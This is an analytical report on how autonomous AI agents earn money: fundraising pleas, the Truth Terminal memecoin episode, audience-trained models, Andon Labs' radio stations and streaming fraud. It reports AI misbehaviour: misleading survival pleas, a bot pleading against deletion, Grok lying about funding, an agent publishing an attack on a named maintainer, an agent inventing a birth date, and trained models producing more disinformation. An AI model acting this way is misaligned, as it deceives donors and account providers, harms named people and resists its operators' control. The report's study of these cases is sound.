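A controlled experiment found that AI can be good at asking for money, despite the poor results of these appeals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company. The company had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and the experiment used the same charity.

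The 2,888 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A computer randomly assigned each one to a text conversation with the AI, a canvasser or, as a control, an AI that discussed an unrelated subject. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person. The researchers told the persuading AI to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. The conversations typically lasted ten minutes. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

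People who had talked to the persuading AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase among those who had talked to a canvasser. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave larger amounts. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type, and the result might be different face to face.

The AI's advantage may come from how much it can write. In the team's experiments on political opinions, the AI sent much longer messages than expert debaters and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited its message length and reply speed to human levels, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The researchers did not repeat this test with donations.

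In the experiment, the researchers recruited the participants, paid them to take part and gave them money they could donate to a famous children's charity. An iLands agent, by contrast, wrote to busy strangers and asked them to give it their own money. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would give to an AI that needs money to keep running.

An agent that had to pay for this audience would have spent far more than its persuasion raised. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £2, more than nine times the 21 pence that the AI's persuasion added to the average donation. Email costs almost nothing to send, but few recipients read an agent's message, let alone talk to it for ten minutes.

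The effect was also temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI or a canvasser did not give detectably more than the control group. An agent with monthly bills would need to find regular donors or keep finding new ones.

### Whether a plea for survival is deceptive

Yun's email truthfully said that every action drained its budget, but it could mislead a reader into thinking that Yun would be gone for good unless a stranger paid. An iLands agent only pauses when it runs out of credits, and the company could add more at any time. The website also has a page called Recharge, which suggests that users can buy credits for their agents.

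An agent's plea for money can be honest even if its user could afford to keep it running, because the user may no longer want to pay. Similarly, a theatre can honestly say it will close without donations even if a rich patron could save it, because the patron may refuse. A draining budget also has an ordinary purpose, since it limits how much an operator can lose on one agent.

Unlike the theatre's patron, iLands caused the shortage by deciding how many credits its agents start with and what happens when they run out. When a stranger pays for credits, the company doesn't have to fund them. iLands is more like an employer who gives staff no lunch and sends them to ask passers-by for food. The staff are telling the truth about having no lunch, but most passers-by would want to know about the employer before they gave anything.

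Whether the agent itself is deceptive depends on what it knows. If it has been told only that it will stop when its balance reaches zero, it may be repeating this accurately, and the people who wrote its instructions are responsible for the false impression. If it also knows that it would only be paused, it has left out a fact that would weaken its appeal for money.

Operators could avoid the problem by having their agents add a sentence to each email: "If my balance reaches zero I will pause, and the company that runs me can restart me at any time." Some people would still give, because they like the agent or want to see what it does next. If an operator leaves the sentence out because it would reduce donations, the appeal depends on readers not knowing that the agent can be restarted. A profile picture of a child is harder to defend, because it encourages people to feel protective towards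 a child who doesn't exist.

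## Truth Terminal and coins that trade on an agent's fame

The iLands agents wrote to strangers asking for a few dollars, and most got nothing. Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on X, received cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars. Most of the people who sent it hoped that a post from the bot would raise the price of coins they already held.

### A bot with an invented religion

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, made Truth Terminal by accident. In early 2024 he set up two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus to talk to each other endlessly and published the conversations on a website, Infinite Backrooms. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the models invented a religion based on goatse, an obscene image that circulated on the early web. According to Blake Dodge's profile in Pirate Wires, Ayrey then tried to train a model to imitate him, using his own chats with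 Claude, but a coding error filled the training data with requests that Claude had refused. The resulting bot was crude, funny and preoccupied with goatse.

Ayrey gave Truth Terminal an X account in the summer of 2024, and it gained about 8,000 followers in its first week. It posted jokes, musings about existence and pleas not to be deleted. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, followed it early on and negotiated a grant with it in public. The bot asked for $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust its model and $20,000 to $30,000 for security "in case I get locked up", as Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. In July, Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin, enough to cover the invented business's bills of $944 a month for more than four years.

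The bot also told Andreessen about an idea for a coin that people could buy only if they had interacted with the bot enough. Users began messaging it in the hope of qualifying. According to the Daily Dot, the bot's goal was to raise $5 million from a coin and spend it on computing, strange films, fart jokes and planting forests.

### GOAT

The bot became rich from a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. An anonymous person created it on 10 October 2024 on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a memecoin within seconds. The name came from the bot's posts, but neither Ayrey nor the bot created the coin, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. The bot soon publicly endorsed GOAT.

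Accounts differ on why the bot promoted the coin. The Information reports that it did so without any prompting from Ayrey, while Squiffs writes that people who had bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it. These accounts could both be true, because a language model's reply depends heavily on the message it is answering, and traders were sending the bot many messages about GOAT. Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every reply the model was likely to produce promoted a coin.

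GOAT's market value (the price of one coin times the number of coins) started at $4,000 and passed $500 million within ten days. Then the price halved in a day. Hoang (2024), in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’*, attributes the fall to a typing error in the account's posts, which made people suspect that a human was writing them. Ayrey blamed the error on the model's limitations, and the price partly recovered. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), discussing the bot in *Truth Terminal* on 22 October, put GOAT's market value at $300 million. It later peaked at $1.3 billion.

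Buyers evidently cared whether an AI had really chosen the coin. Ayrey also had money at stake in the answer because he owned 1.25 million GOAT, according to Hoang. With about a billion coins in existence, his were worth about $375,000 at a total market value of $300 million.

### Who wrote the posts

The model wrote the posts, and Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that Ayrey approved them. He told the Daily Dot that he had the account's login but did not post from it, and that he had deleted only two posts, both containing the goatse image.

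Ayrey could choose what the account posted as well as delete posts, so deletions are a poor measure of his influence. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described generating several continuations of a text, selecting among them and steering towards the most novel. He also mentioned to Dodge "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". Because readers never see the dull or alarming drafts, an account like this can look much wittier than the model behind it.

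The crypto data company Arkham (2024) nevertheless described the bot as posting freely and autonomously, and Horowitz and Andreessen called it an autonomous chatbot. Those descriptions are hard to reconcile with what Ayrey has said about his own role. He may have intervened less in October 2024, when the bot was answering a great many messages, than at other times. But he could change its code or switch it off at any time, as Protos points out, and he chose to let the endorsement stand.

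### How a post becomes a fortune on paper

Creating a coin costs almost nothing. Its creator or early buyers send some of the supply to the agent's wallet, whose address is public, and tell the agent about the coin. If the agent posts about it, some of its followers buy, which pushes up the price. The coins in the agent's wallet are then worth more on paper, and other people notice that sending coins to the agent can be profitable. After GOAT, scammers and fans made thousands of coins in Truth Terminal's honour and sent it some of them.

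Most memecoins trade through a pool, a program that holds a stock of the coin and a stock of money. People buy from and sell to the pool instead of each other. In the usual design, the program sets prices so that the number of coins multiplied by the amount of money stays the same after each trade. A purchase takes coins out and puts money in, which raises the price, and a sale does the reverse, which lowers it.

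Suppose a pool holds 10 million coins and $1 million, so the price is 10 cents. If a billion coins exist in total, their market value is $100 million. An agent that has received 10 million of them appears to own $1 million. If it sells them all at once, the pool then holds 20 million coins, and its money must halve to keep the product of coins and dollars constant. The agent therefore receives $500,000. The price drops to 2.5 cents, and everyone else's coins lose three quarters of their value.

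In general, if the pool holds *R* coins and the agent sells *s*, then

*share of paper value received = R / (R + s)*

An agent that sold 30 million coins would get $750,000, only a quarter of their paper value. If holders sold every coin outside the pool, they would receive a total of $990,000 for coins with a paper value of $99 million. The pool can pay sellers only from the money it contains, which was never more than $1 million.

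This example leaves out fees and assumes that no new buyers arrive. A famous coin trades in several pools and on large exchanges, which makes it easier to sell. An agent could also sell slowly, but its wallet is public, and other traders may rush to sell when they see the agent selling.

Some donated coins can't be sold. Dedaub's *Token Safety Report* (2026) tested coins on four blockchains in the last week of November 2026 and found 50 that a person could buy but not sell, about 1.8% of those with enough money in a pool to trade. One had a pool of about $3 million. Truth Terminal's coins were on a different blockchain and were not among them, but an agent that accepts gifts from strangers can easily collect coins that have a high price and can't be sold.

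### What became of the money

The bot's public wallet held more than $500,000 when GOAT's market value was just under $300 million, according to Blockworks. GOAT later stopped being the wallet's largest holding.

By January 2025 much of the bot's wealth was in Fartcoin, another coin inspired by its posts. Fartcoin's market value reached $2.4 billion that month. Ayrey arranged a private sale on condition that the buyer held the coins "responsibly", according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*. The crypto data site CryptoRank reports that 15 million Fartcoin left the wallet and that the remainder was worth $7.41 million at $1.45 a coin.

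At that price, the coins in the sale were worth about $22 million on paper. Selling them privately avoided crashing the price by dumping them into the pools. But a buyer who promises not to resell quickly would normally expect a discount, so the bot's side probably received less. Even a tenth of the paper value, about $2.2 million, would pay the invented business's bills for 190 years. Truth Terminal therefore very probably covered its running costs, including a good salary for Ayrey.

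The fame also attracted thieves. Dodge reports that an Australian hacked Ayrey, used the access to swindle people with coins and gambled the money away in online casinos. Other people threatened the bot to get it to promote their coins. After one threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave, it posted about that person's coin. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce the bot's contact with crypto traders, which suggests he was no longer trying to make as much money from it as possible.

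In January 2025 he set up a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. In a statement reposted by Coinlive, he described this as a short-term "guardianship" and said the long-term aim is to make Truth Terminal a sovereign, independent entity. Until then, human custodians sign contracts for it. GOAT rose 31% in a day around the announcement, to about 36 cents, still more than 70% below its peak. By the end of 2025, it had lost more than 90%.

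### Creator fees

An agent can also earn money from a coin without selling any of it. Pump.fun takes a fee on each trade and passes part of it to the coin's creator. The fee comes in the currency that traders pay with, so the creator gets spendable money whether the price is rising or falling.

A stranger created GOAT, so Truth Terminal had no claim to creator fees from the coin it made famous. An agent can claim these fees if it launches the coin itself. At 1% of every trade, it would need $94,400 of trading a month to cover the invented business's bills. A coin that attracted $10 million of trading on its first day would bring in $100,000. If trading then settled at $2,000 a day, the fees would fall to $600 a month, and the agent would have to draw on its savings or revive interest in the coin.

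Traders pay the fee when they buy and again when they sell. The agent earns these fees on any kind of trading, even during a panic, whereas an agent that only holds coins at least loses money when its followers do.

### Coins for other agents

Other developers soon began launching agents and coins together, which people can do on a platform called Virtuals. All 70 Virtuals coins that Dedaub analysed in late November 2026 charged a tax on trades, and all 70 allowed someone to change the rate later. Only 0.4% of the coins in Dedaub's whole sample had a changeable tax. Buyers of these coins therefore can't be sure how much tax they will pay when they sell.

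Another project, ai16z, was named as a joke about Andreessen's firm and presented itself as an investment fund run by an AI. Its developers released ElizaOS, a free program for building agents. An agent called aixbt gained a following by posting commentary on crypto markets. Both projects' coins peaked in January 2025 and had lost more than 90% of their value by the end of that year. In January 2026, when the agent forum Moltbook became famous, traders drove up a coin called MOLT by more than 1,800% in a day.

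Coin prices don't show what any of these agents earned. A developer can sell coins while the price is rising and collect fees whether it rises or falls, so a coin that collapses may still have paid for its agent many times over. A person who put $1,000 into ai16z at the peak and kept it there had less than $100 left a year later.

The best evidence on who gains and who loses covers Pump.fun coins in general. Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, recorded every trade on the platform's new coins for 88 hours in September 2026. The money in a new coin's pool comes from its buyers, so any early profit comes from people who buy later. Groups of wallets that repeatedly bought early took out more cash than similarly active early buyers outside the groups. Late buyers paid in more than they took out. This measure counts unsold coins as worthless,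 which somewhat overstates late buyers' losses, but most such coins are hard to sell for much.

Gafarov simulated a trader who copied the successful groups, buying as soon as one of them appeared, under 32 combinations of delays, costs and selling rules. The trader lost money in every combination and did no better than one who bought at random. A follower who buys GOAT's successor after reading an agent's post would probably buy even later than the simulated trader.

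### How many coins take off

A new Pump.fun coin trades in a special starting pool. If buyers put in enough money, the coin "graduates" to an ordinary pool. In July 2026, Arati Uday Kamat, an independent researcher, published an audit of 832,941 launches and reported that 0.198% graduated within 24 hours. News sites and crypto exchanges repeated the figure in many languages.

Kamat withdrew it in September. Kamat (2026) explains in *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin “Success”* that her program watched most coins closely for only a few minutes. It checked a list of the 50 newest coins once a minute, and new launches soon pushed older ones off the list. If the program did not detect a coin graduating within 24 hours, it recorded a "timeout", even if the coin had graduated.

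Kamat's corrected paper, *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026), covers 749,816 launches. The program recorded 1,597 of them graduating, but Kamat no longer treats the rest as failures or gives a graduation rate. She has also withdrawn the numerical results of a companion paper, *Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun* (2026), because its buyer records included sales and missed many purchases.

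Gafarov's data avoid this problem because they come from every block of the blockchain. They contain 200,443 launches and 5,862 graduations, a graduation rate of about 2.9%. Some coins that graduated had launched before the recording began, and some coins launched too late to graduate before it ended. This should have little effect on the rate, because *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) found that half of the coins that graduate do so within about 4.4 minutes.

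| Period | Share of coins graduating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | Below 2% even on the best day | *The Memecoin Phenomenon* |
| Four weeks to mid-March 2025 | Below 1% | Jakobson |
| June 2026 | About 0.8% | The Block |
| 24 July 2026 | 6.7% | The Block |
| 26–30 September 2026 | About 2.9% | Gafarov |

The first row, from *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025), covers the months when GOAT launched and peaked. The Block's *Pump.fun token graduation rate jumps after BOOST changes launch incentives* (2026) reports a July graduation rate about eight times the June average, which implies the 0.8% for June. Kamat's program, which was running in May and early June, recorded a graduation rate of 0.2%, so it probably missed about three quarters of the graduations.

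The jump in July followed a rule change. When a coin graduates, Pump.fun now uses about a fifth of the money that moves to the new pool to buy the coin during the first five minutes, then destroys what it bought. Traders know these purchases are coming, so they bid up coins that are close to graduating. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean the coins were better.

A coin can also graduate and still be worth far too little to give an agent an income. In March 2025 coins graduated at a market value of $52,000, according to Jakobson's *Pump.Fun Token Graduation Rate Plummets*. An agent that had received 1% of the supply would hold $520 on paper, which is less than the invented business's monthly bills. An agent with a large following presumably has better odds of graduating a coin than an anonymous creator, but the coin would have to rise far above $52,000 to support the agent. GOAT's market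 value peaked at 25,000 times that threshold.

### Whether Truth Terminal was a self-made AI millionaire

Blockworks wrote in October 2024 that the bot was well on its way to becoming the first AI millionaire, and many others soon gave it that title. The Fartcoin sale strongly supports the claim that the bot had a million dollars. It involved a real buyer and coins with a paper value of about $22 million, so it would have raised more than $1 million even at a 95% discount. The wallet's early value was only on paper, since the bot could not have sold its GOAT at the quoted price.

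The claim that the bot was self-made is much harder to defend. It needed Ayrey to choose among its drafts, Andreessen to draw attention to it and an anonymous stranger to create the coin. It also needed buyers who believed it was acting alone, and GOAT lost half its price when they began to doubt that. The bot did write the posts that gave GOAT its name, and people gave it coins because they found those posts funny or wanted more of them. No one has shown that Ayrey planned any of this, and he described himself as "not a crypto person at all".

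The money did not legally belong to an AI either. Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was giving his grant to Ayrey, who owned the assets and was responsible for how he promoted them. The foundation has since taken over the wallets, but its human custodians still make the legal decisions. Dodge reports that Truth Terminal has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money.

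## Provocative and mass-produced content as a source of income

Truth Terminal's crude jokes brought it an audience, but its money came from cryptocurrency. An agent can also earn money directly from its audience, as most people who publish online try to do. It can write articles and make songs far faster than a person, and it has no career to lose if it offends people.

### How an audience becomes income

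Some social networks and video sites sell advertising next to a publisher's posts and give the publisher part of the money. Sponsors pay the publisher directly for a mention, and subscribers pay a regular fee for access. Music streaming services divide a common pool of royalties according to how often people play each track, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains.

When payment depends on the size of the audience,

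*income = views × rate per view*

If an advertising scheme paid $2 per thousand views, an agent with the invented business's bills of $944 a month would need 472,000 views a month to cover them. In a real case, Andon Labs' experimental radio stations took in about 21 cents per hour of listening in the summer of 2026. At that rate, the same bills would require about 4,570 hours of listening a month, or an average of six listeners at any moment.

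Payment per view may favour provocation, because a view from an angry reader earns as much as a view from a happy one. Complaints in the replies may even increase earnings, since many platforms promote posts that get a lot of replies.

Provocation can also lower the rate an agent earns per view. Many advertisers don't want their products shown beside offensive material, and sponsors risk being associated with whatever the publisher says next. If an outrageous post triples an agent's views but cuts its rate by three quarters, its income falls by a quarter. Outrage does less to raise or lower subscription income, because people have to like a publication enough to keep paying for it.

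### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025) tested how training on an audience's preferences changes a model. They used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their paper's title, *Moloch's Bargain*, alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

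Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters with different biographies. Each character read two messages about the same item, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In the first, rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to produce more like it. They threw the other message away. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the characters had thought of both messages. The aim was to teach it which parts of a message had worked, where the first method teaches only which message won. Training then minimises

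*loss on the winning message + λ × loss on the audience's thoughts*

where a loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and λ sets the weight of the second part. El and Zou set it to 1.

They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version. A more powerful model, GPT-4o, separately checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

The best-known result, from El and Zou, is that 7.5% more engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% means that, after training with text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's posts, where 50% would be a tie. El and Zou did not measure clicks, shares or reading time. The 188.6% is the relative increase in posts with disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. For example, one post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the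 number of dead as 80, although the article said at least 78. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour also rose slightly, from 1.60% to 1.86%.

For the other tasks, the paper's summary reports 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. Both comparisons combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% comes from Llama trained with the first method, which increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 4.9% comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen trained with the first method, which gained 2.4 points.

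The table below keeps the results of each run together. It covers text feedback, which won more comparisons on average.

| Task | Model | Comparisons won | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
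| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate at the same time, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood.

Of the behaviors El and Zou measured, populist rhetoric is the closest to provocation. After training, the share of campaign statements containing it rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions accused the "radical progressive left" of attacking the Constitution.

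### How much the falsehoods helped

False posts can explain only a small part of Qwen's gain on social media. Even if every post that GPT-4o flagged as false had won its comparison, the other 95% of posts would still have won at least 55% of theirs. An operator could have deleted the flagged posts and kept most of the advantage. The gap between the performance gain and the increase in falsehoods is wider in sales, where Llama gained 5.9 points while its false pitches increased by 0.3 points. GPT-4o may have missed some falsehoods, though it agreed with human reviewers on 18 of 20 social media posts.

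El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more comparisons. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18%, populism rose by 19%, and disinformation in elections did not change. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

With this second audience, Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 77% instead of 189%. The trained model's rate of false posts was 4.79% both times, but the untrained model's was 2.70% instead of 1.66%. An audience can't influence a model that hasn't learned from it. Much of the difference between the two increases is therefore probably chance, since the untrained model produced very few false posts each time.

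### What a simulated audience leaves out

The simulated characters had to choose one of two messages, whereas real people can ignore both, and most do. Real people can also stop following an account that misled them, and other users can correct it in public. An agent that gains 7.5 points in a forced choice might therefore gain no followers.

El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the model had become more persuasive, but nobody in the test spent money or received a product. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the original description did not mention. A customer who received a case made of something else could ask for a refund, and El and Zou suggest that real users might discourage fabrication by punishing it.

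If views split the same way as the choices, Qwen's posts would get 15% more views than with an even split. An agent earning $100 a month from advertising would then earn $115. The extra income may be worth having, but it can't sustain an agent that has hardly any readers.

Model providers could limit this kind of training. OpenAI's service rejected the election data when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it. They found no comparable restrictions on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

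### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent attracted attention with a provocative blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, had turned down code that the agent submitted. He wrote about the post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and the story spread.

Programmers often complain about rejected code, but it was new for a piece of software to retaliate against a named person. Shambaugh's account probably brought the incident far more readers than the agent's own post could have. Many of them read about it on his website or on news sites, where their views earned the agent nothing.

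It is unclear whether anyone earned money from the attack. A blog post earns money only through advertising, sales or donations. At a hypothetical rate of $2 per thousand views, 100,000 views would bring in $200, and the agent would need another scandal the next month to keep earning. The attack would also have made the agent's other work harder, because maintainers who had read about it would have good reason to refuse the agent's code.

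### Four radio stations

Andon Labs gave four models an internet radio station each to test whether agents could build their own audience. Each agent started with $20 and the instruction "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit", according to Shimabukuro (2026). Andon Labs also told them to behave as though the broadcast would never end. The agents bought songs, planned the schedule, spoke between tracks, searched the news, replied to listeners on X and looked for sponsors.

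Barrett Media's *Andon Labs Experiment AI Agents Aren't Ready for Radio* (2026) reports that the four stations took in a few hundred dollars in total during the first six months or so. Gemini found the only real sponsor, which paid $45. The stations had almost no listeners at this stage.

The hosts' behavior also changed over time. Claude became preoccupied with politics, spent its budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air. Andon Labs thinks the subject of this preoccupation was largely arbitrary, and that different news could have led Claude to a different one. Grok kept repeating itself, and Andon Labs eventually paused its station. GPT stayed fairly restrained. A commenter on the Hacker News thread *We let AIs run radio stations* complained of Gemini's "weird corporate jargon" and said Grok had lied about securing funding from the crypto industry.

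Andon Labs published the results in May 2026, and articles such as The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* described the hosts' behaviour. Thousands of people then tuned in. The table covers the period from the public launch on 14 May to 7 July and uses Shimabukuro's summary of the company's figures.

| Host | Hours of listening | Revenue | Revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
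| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | 24 cents |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | 20 cents |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 | 14 cents |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 | 21 cents |

The stations took in about $5,700 in less than eight weeks, many times what they had earned in the previous six months. The odd broadcasts probably helped, because they gave journalists something to write about. But the broadcasts attracted no listeners for months, until Andon Labs publicised them. An operator without a well-known experiment to announce could not count on the same coverage.

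The evidence from the four hosts is mixed on whether odd behavior earns more money. Claude, the most political host, came first, and the restrained GPT earned the least per hour. But Grok, one of the strangest hosts, had the smallest audience, partly because its station was off the air for a time. Andon Labs noticed that Claude often greeted individual listeners and had developed a warmer style, while GPT engaged with listeners less. Claude's popularity could therefore be due more to its friendliness than to its politics. With only one station per model, the results can't separate the two explanations.

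Listeners soon learned to control the hosts. After someone paid Grok one dollar, it treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Others got Gemini to change languages and once to play a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologised. Advertisers would have good reason to avoid a station that strangers can redirect like this.

The revenue also has to cover music and compute. Claude's station averaged $49 a day. If a host makes 20 requests an hour and sends 50,000 tokens of history with each, it uses 24 million input tokens a day. Without caching, those tokens would cost $96 on Claude Opus 5.5 and about $5 on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the choice of model could determine whether the station makes a profit after compute. The agents could buy advertising and write software, but they did little to increase their income and mostly spent what they earned on more songs.

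Commercial broadcasters use AI hosts more cautiously. Radio Tel Aviv's Odelia presents a two-hour programme every weekday, but a person edits its scripts. HIPTHER.FM, which launched in July 2026, has synthetic voices read hourly news about gaming, finance and technology. Such stations can use AI to save on wages or fill hours that nobody would otherwise staff, and neither use requires a provocative host.

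### Two thousand blog posts

An agent can also publish so much that it needs few readers for each item. Qu and colleagues repeat a claim by Benavides (2025) that an agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week through a platform's payments. This is weak evidence, because they cite the claim as an example of how agents could earn money and do not examine the accounts behind it.

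The claim is at least plausible. It amounts to ten cents per post, which a post would earn from 50 views at $2 per thousand. At about 1,000 words each, the 2,000 posts would total about 2.7 million tokens. Writing them would cost about $3 with GPT-5.6 Luna or $53 with Claude Opus 5.5, plus the cost of the input. The agent could then have made a profit after paying for compute, unlike almost every other agent in these experiments.

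At the same pace, the agent would earn about $870 a month, but one good week doesn't show that it could keep this up. Other operators can copy the method for a few dollars. If a hundred do and the number of readers stays the same, each agent gets about a hundredth of the views. The platform may also stop paying for such posts, since it gains little from thousands of articles that hardly anyone reads.

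### AI music and fake listeners

Many people mass-produce music for streaming services to make money. The French service Deezer, which runs software to detect AI-generated tracks, received around 10,000 of them a day in January 2025, and the number has grown steadily since then.

| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of new uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
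| April 2026 | About 75,000 | 44% | 1–2% |

The November figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, and the April figures from TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI-created uploads* (2026). Comparing uploads with streams somewhat exaggerates the failure of AI music, because people also listen to decades of older recordings, and most new songs by human musicians get few listeners too.

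Deezer found that 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fake and didn't come from people, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026). If the same proportion held in April 2026, genuine plays of AI tracks made up between 0.15% and 0.3% of all streams.

The fraud works because of the common pool. Suppose a service has $1,000 to share and its users play tracks a million times, so a musician with 10,000 plays receives $10. A fraudster then uploads AI songs and has bots play them 250,000 times in total. The total for the service rises to 1.25 million plays, the fraudster receives $200, and the musician's share falls to $8. The service pays $1,000 in both cases, so other musicians bear the loss.

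AI makes streaming fraud easier to hide. A song with 250,000 plays and no fans looks suspicious, but a fraudster can spread the same plays over 5,000 AI-generated songs that get 50 plays each. Deezer said in November 2025 that fraud was the main motive behind most AI uploads.

Deezer excludes the fake plays it detects from its royalty calculations, but nobody knows how many it misses. SoundGuys describes it as the only streaming service that labels AI music and publishes the numbers, so there is no comparable evidence on how much fraudsters earn on other services. People using music generators could upload all of these tracks without an autonomous agent. An agent could automate the process, but its operator would be committing fraud.

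The problem for honest AI musicians is that listeners are losing interest. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a report by the data company Luminate that found people growing less fond of AI music as more of it appeared. AI musicians could instead serve an audience that wants their music. Claw-fm, an online station launched in 2026, plays only music by autonomous agents and has a system of royalties and tips for their tracks.

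### Who gains from provocation

The platform where a provocative agent posts is the most likely to profit from it. The platform can sell advertising on every page that real people view, including replies, and it doesn't pay for the agent's tokens. If ten agents compete to outrage the same readers, the platform earns advertising money whichever agent attracts them. But it has to pay for moderation, and it may lose users or advertisers if the material becomes too unpleasant.

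The operator takes more of the risk. It pays for compute whether or not anyone reads the posts, and it is responsible for false or defamatory ones. It may still profit if attention helps another part of its business, as press coverage of the radio stations presumably helped Andon Labs. There is little evidence that provocative content increases the agent's own balance. El and Zou measured preferences without any money involved, and the radio host that earned the most was friendly to its listeners.

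Some advertisers may pay to avoid AI content. In June 2026, the American radio company iHeartMedia introduced a system for selling broadcast advertising under the label "Guaranteed Human", promising that the advertisements will run beside the work of real hosts. If enough advertisers prefer to avoid AI content, its rate per view will fall, and an agent will need a larger audience to earn the same amount.

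## Accounts, identity and hosting: where a human is still needed

An agent can't spend what it has earned until the money reaches an account it can use. Banks and payment companies want to know whom they are paying, and an agent has no passport, date of birth or tax number, so in the online business experiments, people set up accounts for the agents at the start.

### One dollar from customer to server

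To accept card payments, an agent's business needs a payment processor, and card networks require sellers to have a legal registration and a tax number (Xu, *The Agent Economy*, 2026). A person therefore has to give their name before the first sale. Xu puts the usual processing fee at 30 cents plus a percentage. At 3%, the processor would keep 33 cents of a one-dollar payment.

The other 67 cents go to a bank account. Banks ask for a passport, a social security number or a similar document. A company can have an account too, but a person has to open it. The money also counts as somebody's income, and since software can't file a tax return, the operator has to report it and pay any tax.

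To rent a server, the agent needs an account with a cloud company, and it usually needs another with the provider of its model. Opening an account means accepting terms of service, a contract that software can't enter into on its own. The terms bind the account holder, who is responsible for what the agent does with the server. An agent that invents a birth date, as Neon did in Andon Labs' test, may get past the sign-up form, but it gives the company a good reason to close the account later.

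All this may take a person only a few hours, so it adds little to the cost of the business. But the agent depends on other people for as long as it runs. The account holder, the bank, the payment processor and the cloud company can each withdraw access at any time. Cards and logins also expire, as happened to Bottleneck Labs' agent Saul midway through its 24-hour test.

### Lending an agent an account

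The simplest solution is for the operator to open the accounts and let the agent use them up to a limit. Cloud companies have begun to sell this as a service. *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a preview of one such service, which lets agents buy online resources with a user's money. AWS lists long unsupervised sessions and unpredictable models among the risks.

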